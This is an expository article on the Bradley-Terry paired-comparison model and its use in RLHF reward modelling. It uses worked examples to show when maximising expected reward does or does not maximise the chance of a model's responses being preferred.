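# The Bradley-Terry preference model: when maximising reward also maximises the chance of being preferred

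## What is the Bradley-Terry model, and how does it turn rewards into preferences?

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a number and uses the numbers of any two items to calculate the probability that a judge will prefer one to the other. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists applications to chess, wine tasting, university rankings and citations between journals. Most users infer the numbers from observed outcomes, such as which player won or which wine people chose.

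AI developers collect people's choices between pairs of texts that a language model has produced, infer a number for each text, and then train the language model to produce texts with high numbers. This procedure assumes that people are more likely to prefer a text with a higher number. That is provable for single texts under the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, but it can fail for the systems that developers actually train, and how it fails depends on details of the formula.

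### Prompts, responses and rewards

A language model receives a prompt (x), which may be one question or the conversation so far, and returns a response (y). The model gives every possible response some probability and a program then draws one, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A policy (π) is a rule that assigns these probabilities, and π(y|x) is the probability of response y given prompt x. A language model is one kind of policy, and a rule that returns the same response every time is another.

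A reward, r(x, y), is a number for a response y to a given prompt x. Nobody can observe it directly, but people can compare responses. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted by text with a language model, saw two possible responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful one. Many such choices give an estimate of the preference probability P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly drawn judgment will be for y over y′.

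The phrase "randomly drawn judgment" covers two situations. One person may choose y on Monday and y′ on Tuesday, or each person may be consistent while 70% of them favour y and 30% favour y′. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability over a population, by drawing an annotator at random. The Bradley-Terry formula is the same in both situations, even though inconsistency within one person is very different from disagreement between people.

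### One formula in three forms

Suppose that every response to a prompt has a positive strength s(y). The model states that

P(y ≻ y′) = s(y) / (s(y) + s(y′)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response is preferred to its rival is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A response with twice the strength of its rival is therefore preferred two times in three.

Strengths multiply and divide, which makes them awkward to average or to train a network on, so most authors take logarithms. Let the reward be r(y) = ln s(y), where ln is the natural logarithm. The same probability is then

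P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0, so two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred.

Rearranging once more gives the form that is easiest to reason with. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Under Bradley-Terry,

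ln [ P(y ≻ y′) / P(y′ ≻ y) ] = r(y) − r(y′).

In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two items' rewards represents only the log-odds that the first is preferred to the second. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes a passage from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper in which they recommended the logarithmic scale for comparing items.

From here on, we use an example from an appendix to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a paper on training language models directly on preferences. One prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so their strengths are 1, 2 and 9. Each cell below gives the probability that a judge prefers the response on the left to the response at the top. This probability is 1/2 when a response is compared with itself.

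| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (reward 0) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| **B** (reward ln 2) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/11 |
| **C** (reward ln 9) | 9/10 | 9/11 | 1/2 |

C is the strongest response. It beats A nine times in ten and B a little more than eight times in ten.

### What the formula rules out

The table has three free entries, one for each pair, but the model determines them from only two numbers, the reward gap from A to B and the reward gap from B to C. With ten responses, there are 45 pairs and only nine independent gaps. Most tables of preference probabilities therefore do not fit the model.

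The Bradley-Terry model requires odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons. If judges prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If they prefer y₃ to y₂ with probability 0.7, the odds are 7 to 3, or about 2.33 to 1. The odds of y₃ over y₁ must then be 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.778. Observing 0.65 or 0.95 over enough comparisons would refute the model. In the running example, the odds are 2 to 1 for B over A and 4.5 to 1 for C over B, so they are 9 to 1 for C over A. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good derived the whole Bradley-Terry formula from this multiplication rule in 1955. The rule also makes a cycle impossible. If most people preferred y₂ to y₁, y₃ to y₂ and y₁ to y₃, all three odds would be above 1, but the rule requires their product to be 1.

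We can test whether real judgments follow the rule. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) works through a taste test of four variations of one product, with 372 comparisons in all. Tasters preferred the second variation to the first 112 times out of 140, and the fitted model predicted about 116. The overall misfit was 2.02, and chance alone would produce a value above 5.99 one time in twenty, so the data gave no reason to reject the model. Bradley reports that the model usually fits well in food and consumer testing. When it doesn't, one or more items often have a characteristic that the others lack, and judges respond to it whenever such an item appears. Foods that vary in a few familiar qualities are an easy case. Responses from a language model can differ in accuracy, length, tone and candour all at once, so good fits for products such as carbon paper and pork are weak evidence that the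 Bradley-Terry model will fit judgments of those responses.

The preference probabilities do not determine the rewards uniquely. Adding 5 to the rewards of A, B and C leaves every difference between them unchanged, and so every probability in the table. The constant can be different for each prompt. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt fit any set of comparisons equally well, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. A's reward of 0 therefore doesn't show whether A is good or bad. Scores of 3 for a response to a cooking question and 5 for a response to a law question don't show which response is better either, because comparisons within each prompt never connect the two scales.

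Multiplying the rewards, however, changes the probabilities. Doubling all three rewards raises C's lead over A from ln 9 to ln 81, and its chance of winning from 0.90 to about 0.988. Because the size of a reward gap determines the probability under Bradley-Terry, the model contains more information than a ranking, which would only put C above B above A.

### Where the curve comes from

One explanation for why human choice should follow a logistic curve, rather than another S-shaped curve, starts with a judge whose impressions are noisy. On reading response y, the judge forms an impression U(y) = r(y) + ε, where the reward r(y) is fixed and the error ε is random and independent for each response. The judge then picks the response with the higher U(y).

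The distribution of the error settles the formula. Let it be the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side, for which the probability of an error below t is exp(−e^(−t)). With s = e^(r(y)), the probability that U(y) falls below t becomes exp(−s e^(−t)), and the corresponding density is s e^(−t) exp(−s e^(−t)). Let s′ be the strength of the rival y′. Response y wins when its impression takes some value t and the rival's impression falls below t. Summing over all values of t,

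P(y ≻ y′) = ∫ s e^(−t) exp(−s e^(−t)) · exp(−s′ e^(−t)) dt

= [s / (s + s′)] · ∫ (s + s′) e^(−t) exp(−(s + s′) e^(−t)) dt.

The expression inside the last integral is the density of a Gumbel impression with strength s + s′. A density integrates to 1, which leaves s / (s + s′), the Bradley-Terry formula.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* had described the same kind of model in 1927, but with normally distributed errors. An observer compares weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting, and the impression each item makes varies from one occasion to the next. In the simplest version, the impressions vary independently and by the same amount for every item. The probability of preferring y to y′ is then Φ((r(y) − r(y′))/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and r is measured in standard deviations of a single impression.

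Hamilton and colleagues describe Thompson and Singh's 1967 way of choosing between the two error distributions, which assumes that an impression arises from many small stimuli. If the judge averages the stimuli, the impression tends to a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If the strongest stimulus alone determines the impression, it tends to an extreme-value distribution, most notably the Gumbel, which gives Bradley-Terry. This is a motivation for the Bradley-Terry formula and hardly a finding about how people read. Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen other motivations.

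The choice between normal and Gumbel errors matters little when preference probabilities are moderate. For the earlier chain of 0.6 and 0.7, normal errors imply 0.782 for the outer pair and Gumbel errors imply 0.778, and telling these apart would take tens of thousands of comparisons. Bradley mentions a study of typewriter carbon papers in which the two models gave very similar results. The models differ more in lopsided contests. If two preferences of 0.9 are chained, Bradley-Terry gives the weakest item about a 1.2% chance against the strongest, while the normal model gives it about 0.5%. Training that pushes a language model toward ever higher rewards moves it into this lopsided range, where predictions depend more on the assumed curve and comparisons are least informative.

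### From chess and pork to language models

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first published the formula in a paper on chess tournaments, which sources date to either 1928 or 1929. He wanted to rate players who had not all played each other equally often, and tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, paired comparisons then received little study for about 25 years, and the researchers who revived the subject may not have known of Zermelo's paper.

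Ralph Bradley, who developed the model with Milton Terry, came to paired comparisons from taste testing, where judges soon tire if they must rank many samples at once but can manage two at a time. Their 1952 paper included a small experiment on roast pork from pigs fed different diets. The two judges disagreed, and a diet that won one of ten comparisons with the first judge won seven of ten with the second. Thurstone had foreseen this kind of problem, and thought it was safe to pool a group's judgments provided that the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens.

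In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from a principle about choice among any number of options. Luce's axiom implies that the chance of choosing an option from a set is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. If A, B and C have strengths 1, 2 and 9, a judge offered all three would choose them with probabilities 1/12, 2/12 and 9/12. If B is removed, the odds of choosing C over A are still 9 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model is the case of two options, which is why many authors call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

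The best-known scale for this idea is the chess rating system designed by Arpad Elo, a physicist, which the United States Chess Federation has used since 1960 and the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970. Glickman traces its basis to Zermelo's model, but in *The Rating of Chessplayers Past and Present* (1978), Elo builds the standard tables on the normal curve and presents the logistic curve as an alternative. He chose the constants so that the two curves nearly coincide. A 200-point lead means odds of 3.170 to 1 on the normal curve and 3.162 to 1 on the logistic. On the logistic curve, each additional 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten.

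One unit of reward multiplies the odds of winning by e ≈ 2.72, which turns an even contest into a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten, which is e raised to the power 2.303, so 400 points equal 2.303 units of reward and one unit equals 400/2.303 ≈ 174 points. In the running example, B is about 120 points above A, and C is about 382 points above A. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* uses the same figure of 174 and treats reward scores, Elo scores and win fractions as conceptually interchangeable. They are interchangeable for two fixed responses, but the equivalence needs more care when a policy draws its responses at random.

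*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) took the step from rating things to training on the ratings. People watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and marked the one they preferred. The researchers then fitted a reward to those choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, citing Elo's chess ratings as an analogy. Under the formula alone, a reward gap of 7 implies odds of about 1,100 to 1 that a person will choose the better clip, but people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however obvious the better clip is. The researchers therefore added a probability of error that does not shrink to zero as the gap grows.

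### Fitting a reward, then training on it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies these ideas to language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual version. Developers start with a language model, the reference policy (π_ref), that they have already trained on good examples of the task. They draw pairs of responses from it, and people mark the better response in each pair.

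The next step is to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers often build it from the language model itself, with an extra layer on top that produces the number. Let y⁺ be the response that the judge preferred and y⁻ the other one. Training adjusts the network to make the following sum over all comparisons as small as possible:

Loss = −Σ ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

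Each term is minus the logarithm of the probability that Bradley-Terry assigns to the judge's choice. Minimising the sum therefore finds the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. Zermelo used the same method to rate chess players.

Suppose judges choose C over A in 90% of many comparisons. If the network's reward for C exceeds its reward for A by ln 9, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 on each vote for C and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303 on each vote for A, an average of 0.325. A gap of 0, which makes the two equally likely to be chosen, gives a loss of 0.693 on every vote. A gap of 5 overstates the preference for C. The loss is then almost zero when C wins but 5.007 when A does, an average of 0.507. The average loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals the observed 90%. The votes for A keep the gap from growing without limit. If every judge had chosen C, the loss would keep falling as the gap went to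 infinity.

With only two responses, as in that example, a single reward gap can match the single observed frequency. With many responses, the fitted rewards can match all the frequencies only if the odds multiply. Anthropic's researchers checked their own reward models by sorting held-out comparisons by the predicted gap Δ and measuring how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. For models trained only on judgments of helpfulness, the frequencies followed the curve 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. The check covers responses like those in the training data, and their paper also reports serious failures once training drives scores much higher.

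With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy. They could simply maximise the expected reward, meaning the average reward of the responses that the policy gives. In practice they subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and they measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For one prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

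with the sum running over all responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, positive otherwise, and large when π often gives responses that π_ref would hardly ever give. The full objective is to choose the policy that maximises

(average of r(x, y) over prompts x and responses y from π) − τ · (average of KL(π ‖ π_ref) over prompts x),

where τ is the strength of the penalty. Most papers write β for this strength, though Halpern and colleagues use β for its inverse, so that in their survey a larger β means a weaker penalty.

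Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model learned from responses that the reference policy produced, and its scores become unreliable for responses very different from those. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often. Its expected reward is (0 + 0.693 + 2.197)/3 ≈ 0.963, and its KL penalty is zero. A policy that always answers C has an expected reward of 2.197 and a KL divergence of ln 3 ≈ 1.099. When τ = 1, always answering C is better, since its score of 2.197 − 1.099 ≈ 1.099 exceeds 0.963. When τ = 2, the penalty cancels its reward and the reference policy is better. The arbitrary constant in the rewards doesn't affect this comparison, because adding 5 to all three rewards raises every policy's score by 5 and leaves their order unchanged.

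This objective contains no preference probability. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula only in the first step, to convert choices into rewards. It then maximises an average of log-odds, on the assumption that people will prefer the result.

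## When does maximising reward also maximise the chance of being preferred?

How often judges prefer a policy's responses depends on what they compare them with. For each prompt, a judge chooses between one response from the policy π and one from an opponent policy μ. The opponent may be the reference policy, a competitor's model or an earlier version of the same model.

Three numbers can describe how well π does. For a single prompt, with x left out of the notation, they are

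expected reward: R(π) = Σ π(y) r(y)

expected log-odds: L(π, μ) = Σ π(y) μ(y′) ln [ P(y ≻ y′) / P(y′ ≻ y) ]

win rate: W(π, μ) = Σ π(y) μ(y′) P(y ≻ y′).

The first sum runs over responses, and the other two over pairs of responses. With many prompts, we average each number over the prompts. RLHF trains on expected reward, but people usually mean win rate when they say that judges prefer one model to another. Expected log-odds is less familiar, but it connects the two because it is defined using only comparisons and reduces to reward under Bradley-Terry.

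### Expected log-odds and expected reward

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that a judge prefers y to y′ equal r(y) − r(y′). Putting this into the definition gives

L(π, μ) = Σ π(y) μ(y′) [ r(y) − r(y′) ]

= Σ π(y) r(y) − Σ μ(y′) r(y′)

= R(π) − R(μ).

The middle step works because the probabilities in each policy sum to 1. The last term, R(μ), does not depend on π, so expected log-odds and expected reward differ by a constant and rank all policies in the same order. This holds for random policies as well as fixed ones, and for any restriction on which policies are available. It also holds after subtracting the same KL penalty from both quantities. Azar, Rowland and colleagues give this algebra as the first proposition of *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). They study objectives that average a non-decreasing function Ψ of the preference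 probability p. Setting Ψ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) gives expected log-odds, and setting Ψ(p) = p gives win rate.

In the running example, A, B and C have rewards 0, 0.693 and 2.197. A uniform opponent returns each of them a third of the time, so its expected reward is 0.963. Against this opponent, a policy that always returns C has expected log-odds of 2.197 − 0.963 = 1.234.

Always returning C gives expected log-odds of 1.234 against the uniform opponent and wins 73.9% of comparisons. This win rate differs from σ(1.234) ≈ 77.5% because the average of several log-odds is not the log-odds of the average probability.

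The identity works for log-odds because they add along a chain of comparisons, just as odds multiply. Probabilities do not add. B's chance of being preferred to A is 16.7 percentage points above one half, and C's chance against B is 31.8 points above. These margins sum to 48.5 points, but C's chance against A is only 40 points above one half.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, extend the identity to problems where a system acts many times and each action affects the next situation it faces. They start from a margin, a number for how strongly a user favours one outcome over another. If every margin is the difference between the two outcomes' rewards, the policies that no other policy beats on average margin are exactly those with the highest average reward. They also point out that margins can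 take this form only if the margin of A over C always equals the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C.

### Why the response with the highest reward has the highest win rate

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds with finite rewards, and a policy can give any probability to any response, separately for each prompt. Then, for every opponent μ, a policy maximises its win rate against μ if and only if it maximises expected reward. This is true even though win rate is not a constant plus expected reward.

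To prove this, fix one prompt and let w(y) be the win rate of a policy that always returns y:

w(y) = Σ μ(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

Suppose r(y₁) > r(y₂). Whichever y′ the opponent returns, r(y₁) − r(y′) is greater than r(y₂) − r(y′). The logistic function σ is strictly increasing, so y₁ is more likely than y₂ to be preferred to y′. Since this is true for every y′, it is also true on average, so w(y₁) > w(y₂). If two responses have equal rewards, they have equal win rates. Sorting the responses by reward therefore gives the same order as sorting them by win rate.

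A policy's win rate, Σ π(y) w(y), is the average of w(y) over its responses. An average cannot exceed the largest value, and it reaches that value only when all the probability is on responses that have it. The same is true of expected reward, Σ π(y) r(y). Since the responses with the largest w are also those with the largest r, the same policies maximise both averages. If there are several prompts and the policy can choose freely for each, it maximises the average over prompts by maximising the value for each prompt.

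The table shows the result for A, B and C.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected log-odds, uniform opponent | Win rate, uniform opponent | Win rate, opponent always A | Win rate, opponent always C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 0 | −0.963 | 0.311 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| always B | 0.693 | −0.270 | 0.449 | 0.667 | 0.182 |
| always C | 2.197 | 1.234 | 0.739 | 0.900 | 0.500 |

A policy that returns the three responses with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C has a win rate of 0.311 p_A + 0.449 p_B + 0.739 p_C against the uniform opponent. Moving probability from A or B to C raises both this win rate and the expected reward, so both are greatest when p_C = 1. Changing the opponent changes the responses' win rates but not their order. Against an opponent that always returns C, the highest possible win rate is 0.5, which a policy reaches only by always returning C.

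*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves a more general version, in which any strictly increasing function, such as the logarithm, is applied to the preference probability before averaging. A strictly increasing function of σ still increases strictly with reward, so the same argument applies and the same policies are optimal. Win rate and expected log-odds are two cases of this theorem.

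### The conditions of the theorem

The proof requires that the policy can choose any response to each prompt, regardless of its responses to other prompts. It uses only the order of the win rates, not the distances between them. Moving from B to C raises the reward 2.2 times as much as moving from A to B. It raises the win rate 1.4 times as much against an opponent that always returns A, and 3.9 times as much against one that always returns C. These differences don't matter for a policy that can always return C, but they can matter for one that must mix responses. A real language model also uses a single network to answer every prompt, so a change that improves one answer may make another worse.

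The theorem also assumes no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is usually a mixture of responses, and the distances between their rewards matter again.

Rewards must be finite. As Azar and colleagues observe, if judges always prefer y to y′, Bradley-Terry can match that probability of 1 only with an infinite gap in reward. Suppose that a fourth response, D, beats A, B and C every time. A policy that returns D 1% of the time and A otherwise has infinite expected reward, and so does a policy that always returns D. Maximising expected reward therefore cannot distinguish between them, although their win rates against a policy that always returns A are 0.505 and 1. Unanimous preferences may be rare in a large population of judges, but they are common in small samples. If the true preference probability is 0.8, three independent judgments will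 all favour the better response 51% of the time, and the best-fitting rewards will then be infinitely far apart.

There must also be a best response, and the policy must be able to return it every time. In an endless series of responses with rewards −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on, each response would be worse than the next, so no policy would maximise expected reward or win rate. Limiting the length of responses removes this problem because it makes the number of possible texts finite. But language models normally give every possible text some positive probability, so they can approach the policy "always C" without reaching it. A model that returns C 99% of the time and A 1% of the time has an expected reward of 2.175 and a win rate of 0.735 against the uniform opponent, both slightly below the maximum. Zhang and Ranganath avoid this problem by assuming that the available policies include every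 maximiser.

Lastly, the reward must describe the judges who decide the win rate, though a reward model does not have to reproduce it exactly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that, for choosing the best response, it is enough to learn the reward up to a monotonic transformation, a change that keeps the responses in the same order. For example, doubling every reward leaves C first. But an error that lifts B above C would move an unrestricted policy entirely to B, and its win rate against the uniform opponent would fall from 0.739 to 0.449. The correct order is also not enough for the log-odds identity, which ranks random policies correctly only if the learned gaps between rewards are right, at least up to a common factor.

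### Condorcet winners and Nash policies

In voting theory terms, a Condorcet winner is a response that judges prefer to every other response at least half the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the response with the highest reward is always a Condorcet winner, because its reward is at least as high as any other response's, so σ of the gap is at least one half.

A Nash policy is one that no other policy beats more than half the time. The name comes from game theory. Suppose two players each submit a policy, and each player's payoff is the chance that judges prefer their response. If both submit a Nash policy, neither can gain by switching. Always returning the response with the highest reward is a Nash policy, because its win rate against any opponent is an average of probabilities that are all at least one half. If only one response has the highest reward, this is the only Nash policy, because any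 policy that sometimes returns another response loses to the highest-reward policy more than half the time.

The connection between Condorcet winners and Nash policies holds even without the Bradley-Terry assumption. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no two responses are tied, a Nash policy that always returns the same response exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. That policy is then the only Nash policy.

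However, being unbeaten is weaker than being the best choice against every opponent. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. y₁ beats y₂ 51% of the time, y₂ beats y₃ 51% of the time and y₃ beats y₁ 54% of the time, so no reward can fit the preferences. The fourth response, y₄, beats y₁, y₂ and y₃ 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, respectively, so always returning y₄ is the Nash policy. But against an opponent that always returns y₁, the best choice is y₃, which wins 54% of the time, compared with 53% for y₄. Under Bradley-Terry, the response with the highest reward has the highest win rate against every opponent, so always returning it is what game theorists call a dominant strategy.

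### What can replace the Bradley-Terry formula

The proof used only the fact that the logistic function is strictly increasing. The theorem therefore still holds if P(y ≻ y′) = F(r(y) − r(y′)) for any other strictly increasing curve F, such as Thurstone's normal curve. The log-odds identity no longer holds, because it depends on the particular shape of the logistic curve. With normal errors, expected reward corresponds to an average of √2 Φ⁻¹(P), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

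Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, study a condition that involves no reward at all. Preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if we can arrange the responses in an order such that, whenever i stands above j,

P(i ≻ k) ≥ P(j ≻ k) for every response k.

The top response in this order does at least as well as any other against each k, and so against any opponent. Many papers define the condition using three responses: if P(i ≻ j) ≥ 1/2 and P(j ≻ k) ≥ 1/2, then P(i ≻ k) must be at least as large as both of those probabilities. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018) could not find a published proof that the definitions are equivalent, and they give one in *To stay discovered*.

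The version with three responses also gives a short proof of the result. Let a be a Condorcet winner, i any other response and k any response that the opponent might return. If P(i ≻ k) is at least one half, then a beats or ties i and i beats or ties k, so the condition gives P(a ≻ k) ≥ P(i ≻ k). If P(i ≻ k) is below one half, then P(a ≻ k) is larger, because it is at least one half for a Condorcet winner. Averaging over k shows that a's win rate is at least as high as i's. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves this for an opponent that returns all responses equally often, and the same argument works for any other opponent.

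If the probabilities aren't strictly increasing, a response lower in the order may tie with the best one. Shah and colleagues give an example with four cars, numbered from most to least comfortable, that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel. Buyers always choose a car that goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre than the other. Otherwise they choose by comfort, with some randomness. They prefer car 1 to car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 to car 4 with probability 5/8, and car 1 to car 3 with probability 7/8. They always prefer both car 1 and car 2 to car 4, so cars 1 and 2 tie when compared with car 4.

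No single reward for each car can produce these numbers, whatever curve we use. The reward gap between cars 1 and 2 would have to exceed the gap between cars 3 and 4, so the gap between cars 1 and 3 would have to exceed the gap between cars 2 and 4. But car 1 is preferred to car 3 with probability 7/8, while car 2 is preferred to car 4 with probability 1. Car 1 still has the highest win rate against every opponent, tied with car 2 if the opponent always offers car 4.

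Shah and colleagues cite four experimental papers, dating from 1959 to 1997, in which models with one number per item fitted poorly. One of these, by Ballinger and colleagues, reported that the data "soundly rejected" all such models but that strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". This suggests that the theorem's conclusion may hold even where the Bradley-Terry formula does not. None of these experiments used responses from language models, so they only indirectly support applying the conclusion there.

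### Why agreeing with every majority is not enough

A weaker condition, weak stochastic transitivity, requires only that if judges prefer i to j at least half the time, and j to k at least half the time, then they prefer i to k at least half the time. According to *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026), this is enough to rank the responses, apart from ties, with a Condorcet winner at the top. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, a reward can agree with every majority exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. However, maximising such a reward does not always maximise win rate.

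Suppose judges prefer a to b 51% of the time, a to c 51% of the time, and b to c 99% of the time. Each cell below gives the probability that a judge prefers the row's response to the column's, and the last column gives each response's win rate against an opponent that returns all three equally often.

| | against a | against b | against c | uniform opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
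| **b** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| **c** | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A reward that puts a above b and b above c agrees with every majority. Response a is the Condorcet winner, and always returning a is the Nash policy. Yet b has a much higher win rate against the uniform opponent, 0.66 compared with 0.51 for a, because b almost always beats c and loses to a only narrowly. Bradley-Terry excludes this pattern. Under Bradley-Terry, odds of 1.04 to 1 for a over b and 99 to 1 for b over c imply odds of about 103 to 1 for a over c, a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.51.

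The best response now depends on the opponent. Suppose the opponent returns c with probability q. Then a's chance of winning is 0.01 higher than b's when the opponent returns a or b, and 0.48 lower when it returns c. So a has the higher win rate only if 0.01(1 − q) > 0.48q, which requires q to be below 1/49, or about 2%. If the opponent makes the bad mistake of returning c one time in twenty, b is the better choice.

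A slightly stronger condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, does not help. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) defines it as requiring P(i ≻ k) to be at least as large as the smaller of P(i ≻ j) and P(j ≻ k). The example satisfies this because P(a ≻ c) is 0.51, which equals the smaller of 0.51 and 0.99. It does not satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which would require a to beat c at least 99% of the time.

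The average in the last column is a response's Borda score, another term from voting theory, and the response with the highest score is the Borda winner. If the Condorcet winner is a different response, it is more likely to be preferred when the two are compared directly. But a Condorcet winner may not exist, while a Borda winner always does. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015), a paper on algorithms that look for the best option by choosing which pairs to compare, argues that the Borda winner is often the more sensible choice. The Borda winner is also less sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities. In the example above, a is the Condorcet winner only because two probabilities are 0.51 rather than 0.49, and it would take about 10,000 comparisons of each pair to place 0.51 two standard errors above one half.

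*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) reports that in 73.8% of samples of 64 responses to a prompt, the response with the highest Borda score also beat every other response in the sample. If Bradley-Terry held and the estimated probabilities were exact, the figure would be 100%, apart from ties. In the remaining 26.2% of samples, the estimated preferences either had no Condorcet winner or had one with a lower Borda score than another response. Estimation error may account for some of these cases.

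## Why can the two goals disagree when a policy is random or restricted?

The response with the highest reward also has the highest win rate, so a policy that always returns it maximises both. If no allowed policy always returns that response, the allowed policy with the highest expected reward may not have the highest win rate, even if the Bradley-Terry model describes every pairwise judgment exactly.

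### A restriction that reverses the order

An appendix to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* shows this with responses A, B and C, whose rewards are 0, 0.693 and 2.197. Suppose that a policy must return A exactly twice as often as C, but may return B as often as it likes. Every permitted policy is then a blend of two others. One always returns B. The other, which we can call M, returns A two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time. Their expected rewards are

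R(always B) = 0.693

R(M) = 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 2.197 = 0.732.

M has the higher expected reward, but judges choose B over M slightly more than half the time:

P(B ≻ M) = 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99 ≈ 0.505.

Moving probability from B to M therefore always raises expected reward, but it also lowers the win rate against every permitted opponent. The full move lowers the win rate by 1/198, or about half a percentage point, against each of them.

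A model's ignorance can produce something like this restriction. Suppose a model faces many questions of the same kind. For each, it can give a safe, vague answer worth as much as B or pick one of three specific answers, of which one is correct. A correct guess is worth as much as C and a wrong one as much as A. If nothing in the network distinguishes correct guesses from wrong ones, guessing produces, on average, two As for every C. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* describes another way the restriction can arise, in which a policy first sets the probability of B, then divides the rest between A and C. A large KL penalty on the second step would keep the division close to a reference ratio of 2 to 1.

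The paper presents the example as one where maximising reward may disagree with "any reasonable notion of preference optimization". That claim is too strong, because the opponent need not obey the same restriction as the two policies. The table compares these policies against several opponents.

| Opponent | Win rate of always B | Win rate of M |
|---|---|---|
| always A | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| always B | 0.500 | 0.495 |
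| M | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| always C | 0.182 | 0.233 |
| A, B and C equally often | 0.449 | 0.454 |

M does better against an opponent that always returns C, and slightly better against the uniform opponent. M has the highest expected reward in every case, but the win-rate ranking depends on the opponent.

### How win rate changes the attitude to risk

The two goals can disagree because of the shape of the logistic curve. Against an opponent that always returns a response with reward c, a response with reward r wins with probability σ(r − c). This probability rises fastest when the two rewards are equal and hardly changes when they are far apart. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes, in a proof about average win rates, that the curve is concave when r is above c and convex when r is below c. A gamble between two rewards therefore wins less often than a sure reward equal to their average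 if both rewards are above c, and more often if both are below c.

Here are two choices between a sure reward and an even gamble, one against a weak opponent and one against a strong opponent.

| Opponent's reward | Policy | Expected reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always 1 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 0 | 4 or −1, equally often | 1.5 | 63% |
| 4 | always 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 or −3, equally often | 0.5 | 25% |

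Against the weak opponent, the sure reward of 1 already wins more often than not. Rising from 1 to 4 would add 25 percentage points to the chance of winning, but falling from 1 to −1 would subtract 46. The gamble therefore wins only as often as a sure reward of about 0.51, although its average is 1.5. Against the strong opponent, a reward of 1 almost always loses, so falling to −3 subtracts only 5 points, while rising to 4 adds 45. This gamble wins as often as a sure reward of about 2.9, although its average is only 0.5.

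A policy that maximises win rate should usually play safe against a weaker opponent and take risks against a stronger one. A developer's choice of policy may therefore depend on whether they compare the new model with their own reference policy or with the best competitor, even if the judges are the same.

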